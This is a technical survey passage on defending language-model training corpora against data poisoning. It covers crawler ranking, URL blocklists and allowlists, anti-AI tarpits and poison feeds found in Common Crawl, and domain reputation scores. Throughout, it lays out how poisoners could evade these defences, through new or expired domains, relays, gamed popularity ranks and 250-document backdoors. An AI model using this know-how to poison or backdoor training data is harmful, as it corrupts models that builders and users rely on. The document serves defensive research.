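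This design makes the crawler more vulnerable to poisoning because it has no limit per domain and chooses its next pages using the same kind of quality score that poisoned text can already pass. If an attacker tuned a few thousand pages to score well on the public classifier, those pages would move to the front of the queue, and the crawler would then follow their links to the rest of the attacker's sites. Yu and colleagues did not test this attack.

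Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, proposes fetching three pages from each host, scoring them with a classifier, and crawling deeper into the hosts whose samples score best. About half of the variation in quality scores lies between hosts, so a few pages help predict the quality of a host's other pages. In simulations with small budgets, this method found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per page fetched as crawling every host to the same depth. Going deeper into hosts with high harmonic centrality was hardly better than treating all hosts alike.

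Ostendorff's method works host by host, so a builder could combine it with a fixed limit on each domain. Without that limit, the crawler would go deeper into a host full of well-written poisoned text.

Ostendorff also tested how well Common Crawl's actual page budgets match quality, defined as a classifier's estimate of how useful a page is for training. Across 5.7 million hosts, the share of a host's known pages that the crawler had fetched was almost unrelated to their quality, with a rank correlation of −0.08. This is unsurprising because, as he points out, Common Crawl set out to sample the web for many kinds of user. Corpus builders should therefore not treat heavy coverage of a site in the archive as evidence of quality. This finding does not cover the use of link rank as a trust score after the crawl.

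### Whom link ranking leaves out

Ranking sites by links favours those that already have many. Baack argues that this makes content from digitally marginalised communities less likely to reach the archive, and Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* repeats the point. The argument is plausible, but Baack based it on how the procedure works and what staff said about it, and did not count which communities' sites were missing.

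Ostendorff's simulation gives a rough idea of how much variety a crawler loses by visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality. When it could fetch only 10% of the pages, the crawler covered 223 top-level domains (such as .com or .fr) in that order, compared with 422 in random order. Ordering by centrality did not reliably find better pages either. Depending on the classifier, the crawler collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as it did in random order, whereas a crawler with perfect knowledge of each host would have collected 4 to 8 times as many as in random order.

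The archive's skew towards English is harder to attribute to the ranking. Baack writes that most of the archive is in English, although Nagel's figures put English at 46.6% of pages in 2022. Nagel gives several reasons for the skew that are unrelated to links, so a fairer ranking would not change them. The crawler runs from a data centre in Virginia and asks for English first, so multilingual sites often send it their English pages. Nearby servers also respond faster, which favours sites hosted in North America.

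Some of the most prominent sites are missing too, because they block the crawler. Baack names the *New York Times* and Facebook among them. The crawler also waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, which limits it to about 240,000 pages per host in a two-week crawl. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented as a result.

Ostendorff estimates that a single crawl in 2024 left about 58 million high-quality pages unfetched, even though the crawler already had their addresses. Many were on national and regional news sites and scholarly archives, and sites ending in .uk accounted for 23% of them. He assumed, without checking, that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones.

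People who know part of the web can correct for such gaps by choosing seeds for it. Common Crawl accepts donated seeds for particular languages and communities, and its *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes a large donation from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Ten native Arabic speakers each rated 3,000 domains after looking at 20 articles per domain. Linguists rechecked a tenth of the work and sent it back if they agreed with fewer than 90% of the ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o also rated the domains.

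Common Crawl removed every domain that the annotators had rated as low quality or unusable, that the model had rejected, or that appeared to be unreachable. This left 19,001 domains. It found 8,772 of them in its three latest crawls, and 801 of those no longer seemed to contain any Arabic. It removed those 801, which left a final list of 18,200.

Human review of this kind is the most direct check on a source before the crawler visits it, but it is slow. The annotation took about four months, and at that rate the same team would need almost 400 years to review the 35 million domains in a typical crawl. The results also go out of date, since about one in eleven of the domains that Common Crawl could recheck had lost its Arabic content.

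The donated list had a narrower reach than its size suggests because the researchers extracted it from 80 earlier Common Crawl archives. It omitted any Arabic site the crawler had never visited, so the seeds can help the crawler find such a site only if links from the listed sites lead there.

The annotators were also not looking for poisoning. If 250 of a domain's 10,000 pages were poisoned, a random sample of 20 would include at least one poisoned page only about 40% of the time, and the annotator would still have to recognise it.

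## Blocking and admitting sources by list

After the crawler saves a page, the corpus builder still checks it against their own blocklist or allowlist. Large open web corpora mostly use blocklists because a program can look up an address in a list almost instantly, before it does the slower work of extracting the text.

### How URL filtering works

Many builders copy the method of RefinedWeb, an English corpus of five trillion tokens. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes two checks that use only the page's address. The first rejects any page whose domain is on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains. The second searches the address for words that the builders collected and weighted by severity. One unmistakably pornographic word is enough to reject a page, while milder words count only when at least two appear.

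*FLUX* (2026) describes a newer pipeline in which a domain blocklist removed 12,057 documents and three word lists removed another 3,284 in total. Word lists can catch a site that nobody has blocklisted yet, but only if its address contains a listed word. A poisoner who registers a name like garden-tool-reviews.com would pass both checks.

URL filtering removes very few pages. RefinedWeb's builders ran their blocklist on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that for Dolma 3, URL filters using the banned words from RefinedWeb and FineWeb removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool. In the first filtering stage that Graf and colleagues simulated, the simple text rules therefore probably removed far more pages than the URL blocklist.

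Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, applied a blocklist to 96 Common Crawl snapshots as part of a setup they took from RefinedWeb. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends the work to other languages, starting from the roughly 60% of documents that FineWeb's English filter had rejected. FineWeb applied the blocklist before that filter, so a mistaken entry can exclude a site from both corpora, whatever its language.

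### When a list blocks the wrong site

RefinedWeb's builders found that commonly used blocklists wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites. Fewer than 100 of the 4.6 million domains on their list were of this kind, but they were large sites and accounted for much of what the list removed. To find them, the builders counted how many pages each entry matched and manually inspected those with more than 4,000 matches. This is a sensible use of limited time because it finds the mistakes that affect the most pages first, but it leaves small sites on the list unchecked.

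Blocking addresses by the words in them also causes mistakes. A program that looks for short obscenities anywhere in an address will reject addresses containing "Essex" or "Massachusetts". The RefinedWeb paper warns that word rules can easily block medical and legal pages, so its filter requires two matches for the milder words. An English word list can also block harmless pages in other languages. For example, "dick" is German for "thick".

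Other mistakes come from how the program compares an address with the list. A URL filter for Apache's Nutch crawler has separate rules for hosts and domains. A host rule applies only if the whole host name matches, while a domain rule also covers every subdomain. The *FLUX* pipeline looks up only the registered domain and requires an exact match. Suppose the blocklist names a single bad blog, badblog.blogspot.com, and the program shortens the address to blogspot.com before looking it up. The program will not find the entry and will let the blog in. Adding blogspot.com to the list would then block more than five million blogs. It is safer to look up the full host name first and then each shorter form.

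An auditor also needs to know why a site is on a list. RefinedWeb excludes Wikipedia, arXiv and other well-regarded sites because users were expected to combine the corpus with separate, cleaner copies of them. Anyone who reused those exclusions as a list of untrustworthy sources would remove some of the best text available.

### What the lists were made to catch

Penedo and colleagues wanted to exclude fraudulent and adult sites from RefinedWeb, and they counted violent and gambling sites among these. To remove adult content, they used a domain blocklist from Université Toulouse Capitole, a French university that originally compiled it to control web access at universities. Nearly all the entries are adult sites, with phishing sites a distant second.

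The university also publishes a malware list. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) tested what this list and two others would block in real internet traffic. All three aim to leave adult, gambling and advertising sites alone and block only threats to visitors, such as pages that steal passwords or infect computers. A site with 250 well-written poisoned documents does neither, and its owner has every reason to avoid anything that might get it listed.

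These lists therefore offer almost no protection against poisoning. They would catch only a poisoner who bought a domain with a bad past or published on a site already listed for another reason. To block poisoned sources on purpose, a builder needs a list compiled by someone who looked for them.

### Blocking disclosed tarpits and poison feeds

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the output of anti-AI tools, which is much of the work needed to build such a list. They collected 173 candidate addresses from Reddit discussions, then removed news links, code hosts and the like, leaving eight that users had disclosed as serving generated text to crawlers. They searched Common Crawl's index for each address and downloaded the archived pages. They counted a page only if it contained the tool's output, because the archive can include a site without including any of its generated text.

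Three of the eight had output in the archive from January to June 2026:

| Address | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **704** | **564** |

Nepenthes strings words together according to how often they follow one another in real text. The blogger's tarpit works similarly but reuses a small set of pages under many addresses.

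The other five addresses stayed out for ordinary reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, another needed a web browser to display its text, a third returned only "too many requests" errors, and a fourth served normal blog posts. The fifth, an independent site running Poison Fountain, had no record in Common Crawl.

Blocking the three captured addresses would have kept all of this out, but the number of captures is a poor guide to which block matters most. When Zhang and colleagues ran the archived pages through a reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% of the Nepenthes pages survived (about 15 documents), compared with 69.1% of those from the blogger's tarpit (about 38). The blogger's tarpit is part of a personal website, so blocking the whole domain would probably remove honest posts too. If the tarpit has its own folder, it is enough to block that folder, which Apache's filter allows.

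The tarpit page that got into FineWeb came from the Nepenthes maze. The released corpus covers crawls up to June 2025, and Common Crawl had captured 53 maze pages in four of them. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb's text from two of those crawls, more than 443 million documents, for the 36 maze pages captured in them. They found one, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's record to the second. This agrees well with their reproduction of the pipeline, where a survival rate of 3.0% predicts that about one of the 36 pages would remain.

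The find shows that a page put up by an outsider can get into a training corpus. The crawler took the page, which then passed every filter, including the URL blocklist. The maze had been public since January 2025. One page of nonsense among hundreds of millions will not change a model, though the researchers did not train one to check.

### What disclosure misses

A list built from public disclosures misses any site that nobody has disclosed. Zhang and colleagues also checked two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, and found that Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct documents of Iocaine's output from them. They left these sites out of the main count because no Reddit post in their data mentioned either one as a tarpit. With the two sites included, the disclosed addresses account for only 11.5% of the tool output found in the archive. The gap did little damage in this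 case because Iocaine's pages are mostly strings of words and links that FineWeb's filters remove. But the list would also miss an undisclosed poisoner whose text was written well enough that it could pass those filters.

Relays are harder to block. Poison Fountain's developer runs the feed at one address but encourages others to relay it through their own websites, and publishes settings for common web servers to do this. When a relay's server detects a crawler, it fetches a fresh page from the feed and returns it as its own. The crawler then records the page under the relay's domain, so blocking the feed's address has no effect.

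Searching the corpus for known Poison Fountain text would not find relays either, because the feed generates a new page for every request. Across 2,000 responses, every error that the annotators confirmed appeared exactly once. The phrases that recurred were ordinary, such as licence notices and real function names. The developer also released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every relay without any action by the relay's owner.

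No one knows how much relayed text has reached training corpora. The one independent site that Zhang and colleagues checked had no record in Common Crawl, so the evidence for this escape route comes only from how the tool works. A builder who identifies a relay can block its whole domain and lose only what the archive captured before the relay began, because the owner is already withholding the real pages from crawlers.

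A useful blocklist for code has to name accounts or repositories, because no builder will block all of github.com. A tool called Slopinator, for example, wraps Poison Fountain's code in repositories and uploads them to GitHub, and the uploader can open a new account when one is blocked.

A builder can apply today's blocklist to pages crawled years ago, so a disclosure about a source still helps if it comes long after the crawl but before training starts. Once a model has trained on the text, removing the source only protects later models. Builders therefore have good reason to update the list just before each build and to record its date.

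### How builders have made allowlists

An allowlist excludes unknown sites, so the difficulty is in deciding which sites to admit. Four corpora show how differently builders have made that choice, and none of those builders was trying to stop poisoning.

OpenAI built WebText in 2019 to train GPT-2, using Reddit votes to select pages. According to Penedo and colleagues, the corpus admitted pages outside Wikipedia if a Reddit post with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes) had linked to them. In their paper on GPT-2, Radford and colleagues treated the votes as a sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. They counted 45 million links, which yielded slightly more than 8 million documents after cleaning and deduplication. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text without any training for those tests, but they did not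 compare WebText with an unselected corpus of the same size.

The Reddit rule would be a weak defence. Reddit counts the poster's own vote, so two more accounts could have lifted a link to three karma, unless Reddit noticed. Three people, or one person with three accounts, could have voted in all 250 documents of the gibberish experiment. The rule also applied to each page separately and did not require anyone to know anything about the site hosting it.

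BigScience, an international group of volunteer researchers, built the ROOTS corpus in 2022 to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The group relied on people who knew the languages to help choose sources. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, describe hackathons where language-processing communities listed domains to collect. The volunteers named about 600 sites, and the builders took the pages from Common Crawl. Sources that the community had chosen and documented, including many existing datasets, made up about 62% of ROOTS. The rest came from OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl, because the chosen sources did not supply enough text. BLOOM's makers reported competitive results on a range of tests, but these are weak evidence about the site list on its own because ROOTS also included other sources.

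The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus that Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released in 2025, contains only text in the public domain or under an open licence. For its web subset, the builders searched Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons licence, which allows others to reuse a work. They then manually checked the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text and kept 537. They rejected the rest mostly because a licence notice on a page may apply only to a photograph or to some of the text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile and found them competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power. The web subset is only a small part of the corpus, so this result is evidence about openly licensed text in general.

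The licence check improves security by accident. An attacker can put a Creative Commons notice on a new site for free, but a site with 250 documents would never be among the 1,000 largest. Posting on one of the 537 sites would work better, if any of them accept public contributions. Reviewers could confirm a licence without reading the articles, so they would not have found poisoned text on a site that passed.

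Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues released in 2025, contains about two trillion tokens. Like the Common Pile, it admits text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence. Its builders mostly selected whole collections, such as digitised books and newspapers, government documents, scientific articles and code. Old print predates language models, so nobody could have written it to influence one, and an attacker would have to alter the digital copy. The collection's code and recent web text lack this protection. In a small-scale comparison run by the Common Pile's makers, models trained on their corpus did better than models trained on Common Corpus, but the tests were in English, which put the multilingual Common Corpus at a disadvantage.

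### Do selected sources make better models?

Builders often assume that hand-picked sources also produce better models, in which case security would come free. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* tested this by training the same models on different corpora. One was RefinedWeb, which is web text filtered by rules and a blocklist. Another was The Pile, a well-known mixture of selected sources such as books, papers and code, along with some web text. Across six tasks, the models scored as follows:

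| Corpus | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| C4, an older filtered web corpus | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% |

The open web did slightly worse than the selected sources before cleaning and better after it. This does not show that selection hurts, because the corpora also differ in how thoroughly their builders removed duplicates, and the tasks test common sense and reading more than the technical knowledge that The Pile is rich in. But it does mean that a builder who chooses an allowlist for security should not count on better test scores to make up for the lost text.

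Allowlists leave out a lot of text. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as Common Corpus. An allowlist can also shrink after it is finished, and the sources a builder most wants often belong to the owners most able to restrict access. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully off limits to crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

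### Whose writing the lists remove

Allowlists and blocklists both treat people unequally, but the best measurements are of related filters, not the lists themselves. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven of the filters they found. They did not test URL blocklists, although their survey included them.

The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a Common Crawl snapshot. They found people's names in the documents and matched them to a database of 10.8 million individuals with recorded gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions, and two-thirds were of Western men. The researchers then measured how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to cover people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

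| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General list of banned words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The general word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men. Some of these removals were intended, since pornographic actor was the occupation that this list and the other harm filters removed most often among Western women. Others were mistakes. The most common match on the general list was "dick", which is also a man's first name, and one of the most common on the hate-speech list was "married to". Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the filters aimed at harmful text always affect women most, but in their own figures the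 hate-speech list removed mentions of post-colonial men more often than mentions of Western women.

A blocklist of adult sites probably has a similar effect, because it removes many pages about women who work in pornography and few about anyone else. But it removes under 1% of pages, so its overall effect on the corpus must be small unless it wrongly blocks a large platform.

The two similarity filters are the closest thing in the study to an allowlist. Each is a classifier trained to recognise text from an approved source, and it rejects text that differs too much from it. GPT-3's builders used the same technique. These filters remove far more text than any word list, and the losses affect men more. They also did little to keep out unpleasant content. Of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, 69.3% passed the WebText filter, compared with 55% of all sentences.

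This study measured who is written about, which can differ from who writes. Two older studies looked at the writing itself. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated that C4's banned-word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, ran it on American high school newspapers, and found that it favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

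Both are warnings for anyone writing an allowlist, because people also tend to approve of writing that resembles what they already read. A list of respected English-language sites would probably include plenty of newspapers and universities but few places where people write in dialect. Crawl ranking causes further omissions, because a list can admit only pages that the crawler has fetched. One partial remedy, used for ROOTS, is to ask speakers of each language to choose the sites, though the volunteers could name only those they knew.

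For a small language, an allowlist can also concentrate risk. If speakers approve 50 sites, each may supply a large share of the model's training text in that language, so an attacker who can write on one of them can poison the training data efficiently. A blocklist may cover the language poorly and let through both adult sites and spam.

### Choosing between them

The strongest argument for an allowlist is that an attacker can't get documents into the corpus just by registering new domains. A blocklist admits new domains by default. Suppose an attacker spreads 250 documents over 25 domains, and the builder finds and blocks all 25. At the $10 per domain assumed earlier, the attacker can start again for another $250, and the builder has to repeat the whole search. An allowlist of 537 sites would exclude the new domains automatically. The attacker would have to publish on a listed site, get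 a new one approved, or take over a listed domain, since a domain can stay on the list after its owner has changed.

An allowlist therefore makes most sense when the builder can do without the text it excludes. Fine-tuning sets are an obvious case. They are small enough for people to review their sources, and the evidence that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for an attack is strongest for fine-tuning. For pretraining, Common Corpus suggests that a builder can find about two trillion tokens in approved collections. A builder who needs more than that cannot practically review enough sites, and needs a blocklist together with controls that work on unreviewed sites.

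A builder can also combine an allowlist with a blocklist, for example by admitting approved sites in full and taking only a little text from each site on neither list. This keeps some of the variety of the open web, and an attacker using new domains has to buy many of them to place much text.

| Corpus | Languages | Main threat | List to use | What can still get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set | Any | Planted backdoors | Allowlist, with a reviewer who reads each language | Text that outsiders post on approved sites |
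| Up to about 2 trillion tokens | Those with large public archives | Planted backdoors | Allowlist of collections and sites, checked for who can write on them | The same, along with anything altered in the archives |
| Up to about 2 trillion tokens | Small languages and dialects | Planted backdoors | Allowlist chosen by speakers, with a little text from each unlisted site | Poison on approved sites, and small amounts from many new ones |
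| Many trillions of tokens | Mainly English | Known tarpits and poison feeds | Blocklist, with newly disclosed addresses added before each build | Relays and anything undisclosed |
| Many trillions of tokens | Mainly English | Backdoors on new domains | Blocklist, but with caps and reputation signals doing most of the work | Poison spread thinly over many domains |
| Many trillions of tokens | Many | Adult, fraudulent and malicious sites | Blocklist, with its largest matches checked separately in each language | Sites in languages that the list covers badly |

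## Scoring domains by age, links and reliability

A builder who relies on a blocklist still has to decide what to do with the millions of sites that nobody has reviewed. The builder can combine several reputation signals into a score for each domain and use it to admit, limit or exclude the domain's text. The usual signals are the domain's age, its popularity, the sites that link to it and the opinions of professional raters. Nobody designed them to find poisoned text, and most of the evidence for them comes from research on malware, spam and misinformation.

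### Three ways to date a domain

A domain's registration date comes from the record its registry keeps. Anyone can look up a date, but collecting millions of them is hard because the records have no common format. Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems*, found dates for only 80% of their domains and treated the rest as brand new. The date can also be misleading. A name usually keeps its old date when the owner sells it or a buyer gets it at auction before the registry deletes it, but it gets a new date if it lapses completely and someone registers it again.

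The first-seen date is the earliest trace of a domain in a web archive, in Common Crawl's index or in a database of past DNS lookups, the requests that translate a name into a network address. It can be later than the registration date, since a name can lie dormant for months before anyone looks it up, as *The modality of mortality in domain names* (2019) points out. It can also be much earlier if the name lapsed and was registered again, because archives keep their copies of the old site. An attacker who can't backdate a page in an archive can therefore still get an old first-seen date by buying a name that the archive already holds.

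The time under the present owner matters most, because an old reputation is only informative if the people who earned it still run the site. No public record reliably shows this. Galloway and colleagues encountered the problem when they collected 118,000 domains from an online business directory as examples of honest small sites. Many listings were out of date, and advertising companies with poor reputations had bought some of the expired names to exploit the trust they still had. The researchers therefore removed any domain whose history showed more than one registrar (the company that sells the registration) or a gap between registrations. This and other checks left 84,000 domains.

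A corpus builder could reasonably copy their test, but it rejects honest owners who have switched registrars and misses sales that leave the registrar unchanged. Their records also went back only to 2019, so they would not show earlier changes of owner.

Whichever date a builder uses, the age should be the domain's age when the crawler saved the page. Suppose a gardening magazine let its domain lapse in 2022 and a stranger registered it in 2023. Pages that Common Crawl saved in 2018 are still the magazine's work, so the builder has no reason to penalise them for the change of owner. But a page saved in 2024 should get no credit for the magazine's long history.

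A minimum domain age mostly delays an attacker. Holding 25 domains for two years would cost $500 at the $10 per domain per year assumed earlier.

### Predicting abuse from registration and DNS records

Security researchers have long tried to identify harmful domains before anyone reports them. *INFERMAL* (2025) explains that spammers and malware operators constantly need new domain names because each one stops being useful once it is blocklisted. Their registrations cluster at certain registrars and under certain domain endings. One example is Freenom, a company that managed five endings, including .tk, and gave names away.

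*PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) uses the habits of such buyers to assess a domain when it is registered. The system uses 22 features, and some of these are whether someone registered hundreds of names at once and whether the names look random or contain digits (TheDomains, *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration*, 2016). In a test on five months of registration records covering 12.8 million .com and .net domains, it detected 70% of the abusive domains and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the others.

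The share of these flags that are correct depends on how common abuse is. Desmet reports in *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the EU TLD* that 20,870 of 824,121 new .eu domains, or 2.5%, ended up on blocklists. At that rate, 100,000 new domains would include 2,500 abusive ones. PREDATOR would catch 1,750 of them and wrongly flag about 340 legitimate domains, so 84% of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows how many new domains people register to poison training data. If it were one in 10,000, the same error rates would produce 7 correct flags and about 350 wrong ones per 100,000 new domains.

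A corpus builder could accept those mistakes, since excluding 0.35% of new domains would remove very little text. A bigger concern is that the system may catch fewer than 70% of poisoners. Desmet cites a finding that 60% of malicious domains are active for only one day after registration, whereas a poisoner wants a site to stay up until a crawler has visited. A poisoner may also need only 25 domains, and can register them one at a time under ordinary names.

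Notos, an earlier system, judges domains by how they behave once they are in use. Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, in *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS*, collected DNS lookups in 2009 from sources that included an internet provider with 1.4 million users. For each domain, Notos examines the network addresses it has pointed to, the other names found on the same networks, and any malware that has contacted them. Attackers tend to move between networks to avoid being blocked, while professionally run sites stay put. The researchers tested Notos on 9,530 known bad domains, then repeated the test with larger sets of popular sites as the honest examples:

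| Honest sites in the test | Bad domains detected | Honest sites wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 most popular | 96.8% | 0.38% |
| 10,000 most popular | 93.6% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 most popular | 80.6% | 0.6% |

Antonakakis and colleagues give the first row as their main result, but the last row is the most relevant to a web corpus. They suspect that accuracy fell because many of the less popular sites are not professionally run. Most sites in a crawl are far smaller, so accuracy on them could be even lower.

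Both studies used spam and malware domains as their bad examples, and neither tested sites that carry poisoned training text. The two systems are therefore most useful as a faster version of the malware blocklists described earlier, and would probably miss most poisoners for the same reason.

### Popularity ranks

Tranco is a public list of the million most popular domains. It averages several other rankings, which draw on DNS lookups, browser use and links, so it changes less from day to day than any one of them. Security researchers often treat its highest-ranked domains as examples of honest sites. Popularity features were the most important group in the reputation model that Galloway and colleagues built to study attacks.

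For $10, Galloway and colleagues got a test domain into Tranco's top million within ten days and into the top 500,000 within two weeks. In a simulation, a top-500,000 rank was enough to make their model accept all 200 malicious domains they tried. Longer registration alone got only 4% to 6% of the domains accepted and cost $15 to $60 per domain. A commercial reputation system was harder to fool with a false rank, but it was fooled when the domain also had a longer registration.

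When the researchers dropped popularity from the model, the rate of false alarms rose more than fivefold. For their own set of honest sites, they trusted only domains that had stayed in the top 100,000 every day for 60 days, which 91,500 of the 100,000 had done. An attacker would find that standard harder to meet because they would need a much better rank and have to hold it for two months.

Using Tranco as an allowlist would exclude most of the web, because its million domains are less than 3% of the 35 million in a typical crawl. Tranco also ranks whole platforms, so every new blog on blogspot.com has the same rank as the largest ones. The list therefore works better as one part of a score for domains where the operator writes all the text.

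### Spreading trust from vetted sites

Harmonic centrality, the measure behind Common Crawl's ranking, counts links from any site. TrustRank counts only trust that started at sites a person has checked. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, designed it for search engines, based on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. An expert examines a small number of pages and approves the good ones. A program then calculates the trust *t* of every page *p* with this rule:

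t(*p*) = 0.85 · Σ t(*q*)/ω(*q*) + 0.15 · d(*p*)

The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and ω(*q*) is the number of pages that *q* links to. The value of d(*p*) is one divided by the number of approved pages if the expert approved *p*, and zero otherwise. The program starts with t = d and applies the rule 20 times. In each round, every page splits its trust equally among the pages it links to, 15% is lost at each link, and the approved pages receive new trust.

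Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate this with seven pages. The expert examines pages 2, 4 and 5 and approves pages 2 and 4, so each approved page has a *d* of 0.5.

| Page | Quality | Pages linking to it | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | None | 0 |
| 2 | Good, approved | 1 and 3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | 2 and 6 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Good, approved | 2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Bad, rejected | 4 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Bad | 5 | 0.05 |
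| 7 | Bad | 5 | 0.05 |

Page 2 links to two pages, so page 4 gets half of page 2's trust. Page 4's score is 0.85 × 0.09 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.15. Page 4 links only to page 5, which gets 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13.

The method scores two pages wrongly here. Page 1 is good but scores zero because no other page links to it. The expert had already rejected page 5 as bad, but it still scores higher than page 3. The rule doesn't take rejections into account, so a builder would have to block rejected sites separately.

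Gyöngyi and colleagues also tried TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They examined 1,250 candidates and approved 178, all with an identifiable organisation responsible for the content. They then judged a separate sample and found that 135 of its 748 usable sites were spam. When they divided the TrustRank ranking into 20 bands, the top five contained almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the sites in PageRank's second band were spam.

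Further down the ranking, TrustRank was much less useful. Of the sampled sites in the top ten bands, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and these bands contained only 55% of the good sites. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good sites from the bad among them.

One clear advantage of TrustRank against poisoning is that an isolated link farm gets no trust, however large it is, because no trust starts there. The attacker needs a link from a site that already has trust and, as with PageRank, that link is worth less if the site has many other outgoing links.

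Getting one good link may not be very hard, though. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers who post links on unmoderated message boards, or who copy useful reference pages to attract links from honest sites. A domain that changes owners also keeps its old links and the trust that comes with them.

### Expert ratings and predicted credibility

Fact-checkers and media organisations rate news sites for qualities such as accuracy and transparency. A good rating is hard to fake because somebody reads the site before rating it. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of these ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) and found that most were highly correlated. They then combined the sets into a single score for each of 11,520 domains, estimating missing ratings statistically.

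The agreement among raters suggests that a builder's choice of rater will not change the order of sites much. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are correct, because the raters may make the same mistakes. An unreliable newspaper is also not necessarily poisoned, and a careful one may have a comments section where anyone can post. Coverage is an even bigger limit, since the 11,520 rated domains are about 0.03% of those in a typical crawl.

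Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*, tried to predict ratings for the rest of the web. They built monthly maps from Common Crawl's data, each with at least 45 million domains and about a billion links, and added text from the sites. They trained models on part of the combined ratings, which run from 0 to 1, and tested them on domains they had held back. These are the results for December 2024:

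| Information the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (it gave every site the average rating) | 0.167 |
| Domain name only, judged by a general language model | 0.162 |
| Links | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 |

Kondrup and colleagues present this as a reduction in error from 0.162 to 0.107. The starting point is hardly better than giving every site the same rating, so links and text together remove about a third of the error. The best model's worst mistake was still 0.515, or half the scale. The model is accurate enough to sort many sites roughly, but its score alone is not enough reason to exclude a particular site.

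Links also added little when the model already used the text. A poisoner controls all the text on their own site, so one who writes like a reputable publisher might get a high score, although the researchers did not test this.

In a second experiment, the models classified domains as credible or not credible. The best reached 85% accuracy, compared with 53% for giving every domain the same answer. About 98% of the 662,575 labels came from collections of phishing and legitimate addresses, so the result mostly reflects how well the models detect phishing. A model trained only on misinformation labels got 47% of the mixed test set right. If learning to recognise misinformation does not help a model recognise phishing, there is little reason to expect either to help it recognise poisoned training text.

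Scores based on links alone also went out of date quickly. One such model, trained on October's data, was right 73.0% of the time in October and 47.5% in November. The accuracy of a model that also used text fell only from 81.4% to 81.2%. Just 19% of the links appeared in all three months of the study. Ostendorff found that link ranks change slowly, but a model that learns from the detailed pattern of links apparently needs retraining for each crawl.

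### Stars on GitHub

GitHub users star repositories to show interest or approval, and some builders use stars as a reputation signal, keeping only code from repositories with enough of them. In *SantaCoder* (2023), Ben Allal and colleagues tested whether this makes a better model. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Java, JavaScript and Python code, one of them only on files from repositories with at least five stars.

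The model trained on code filtered by stars did clearly worse at writing code. The filter had removed more than 60% of the data, which might explain the result, but the model fell behind early in training, before the smaller amount of data should have mattered much. The researchers concluded that the starred code was also worse training material. The experiment did not involve poisoning, so it shows only that filtering by stars may reduce a model's quality.

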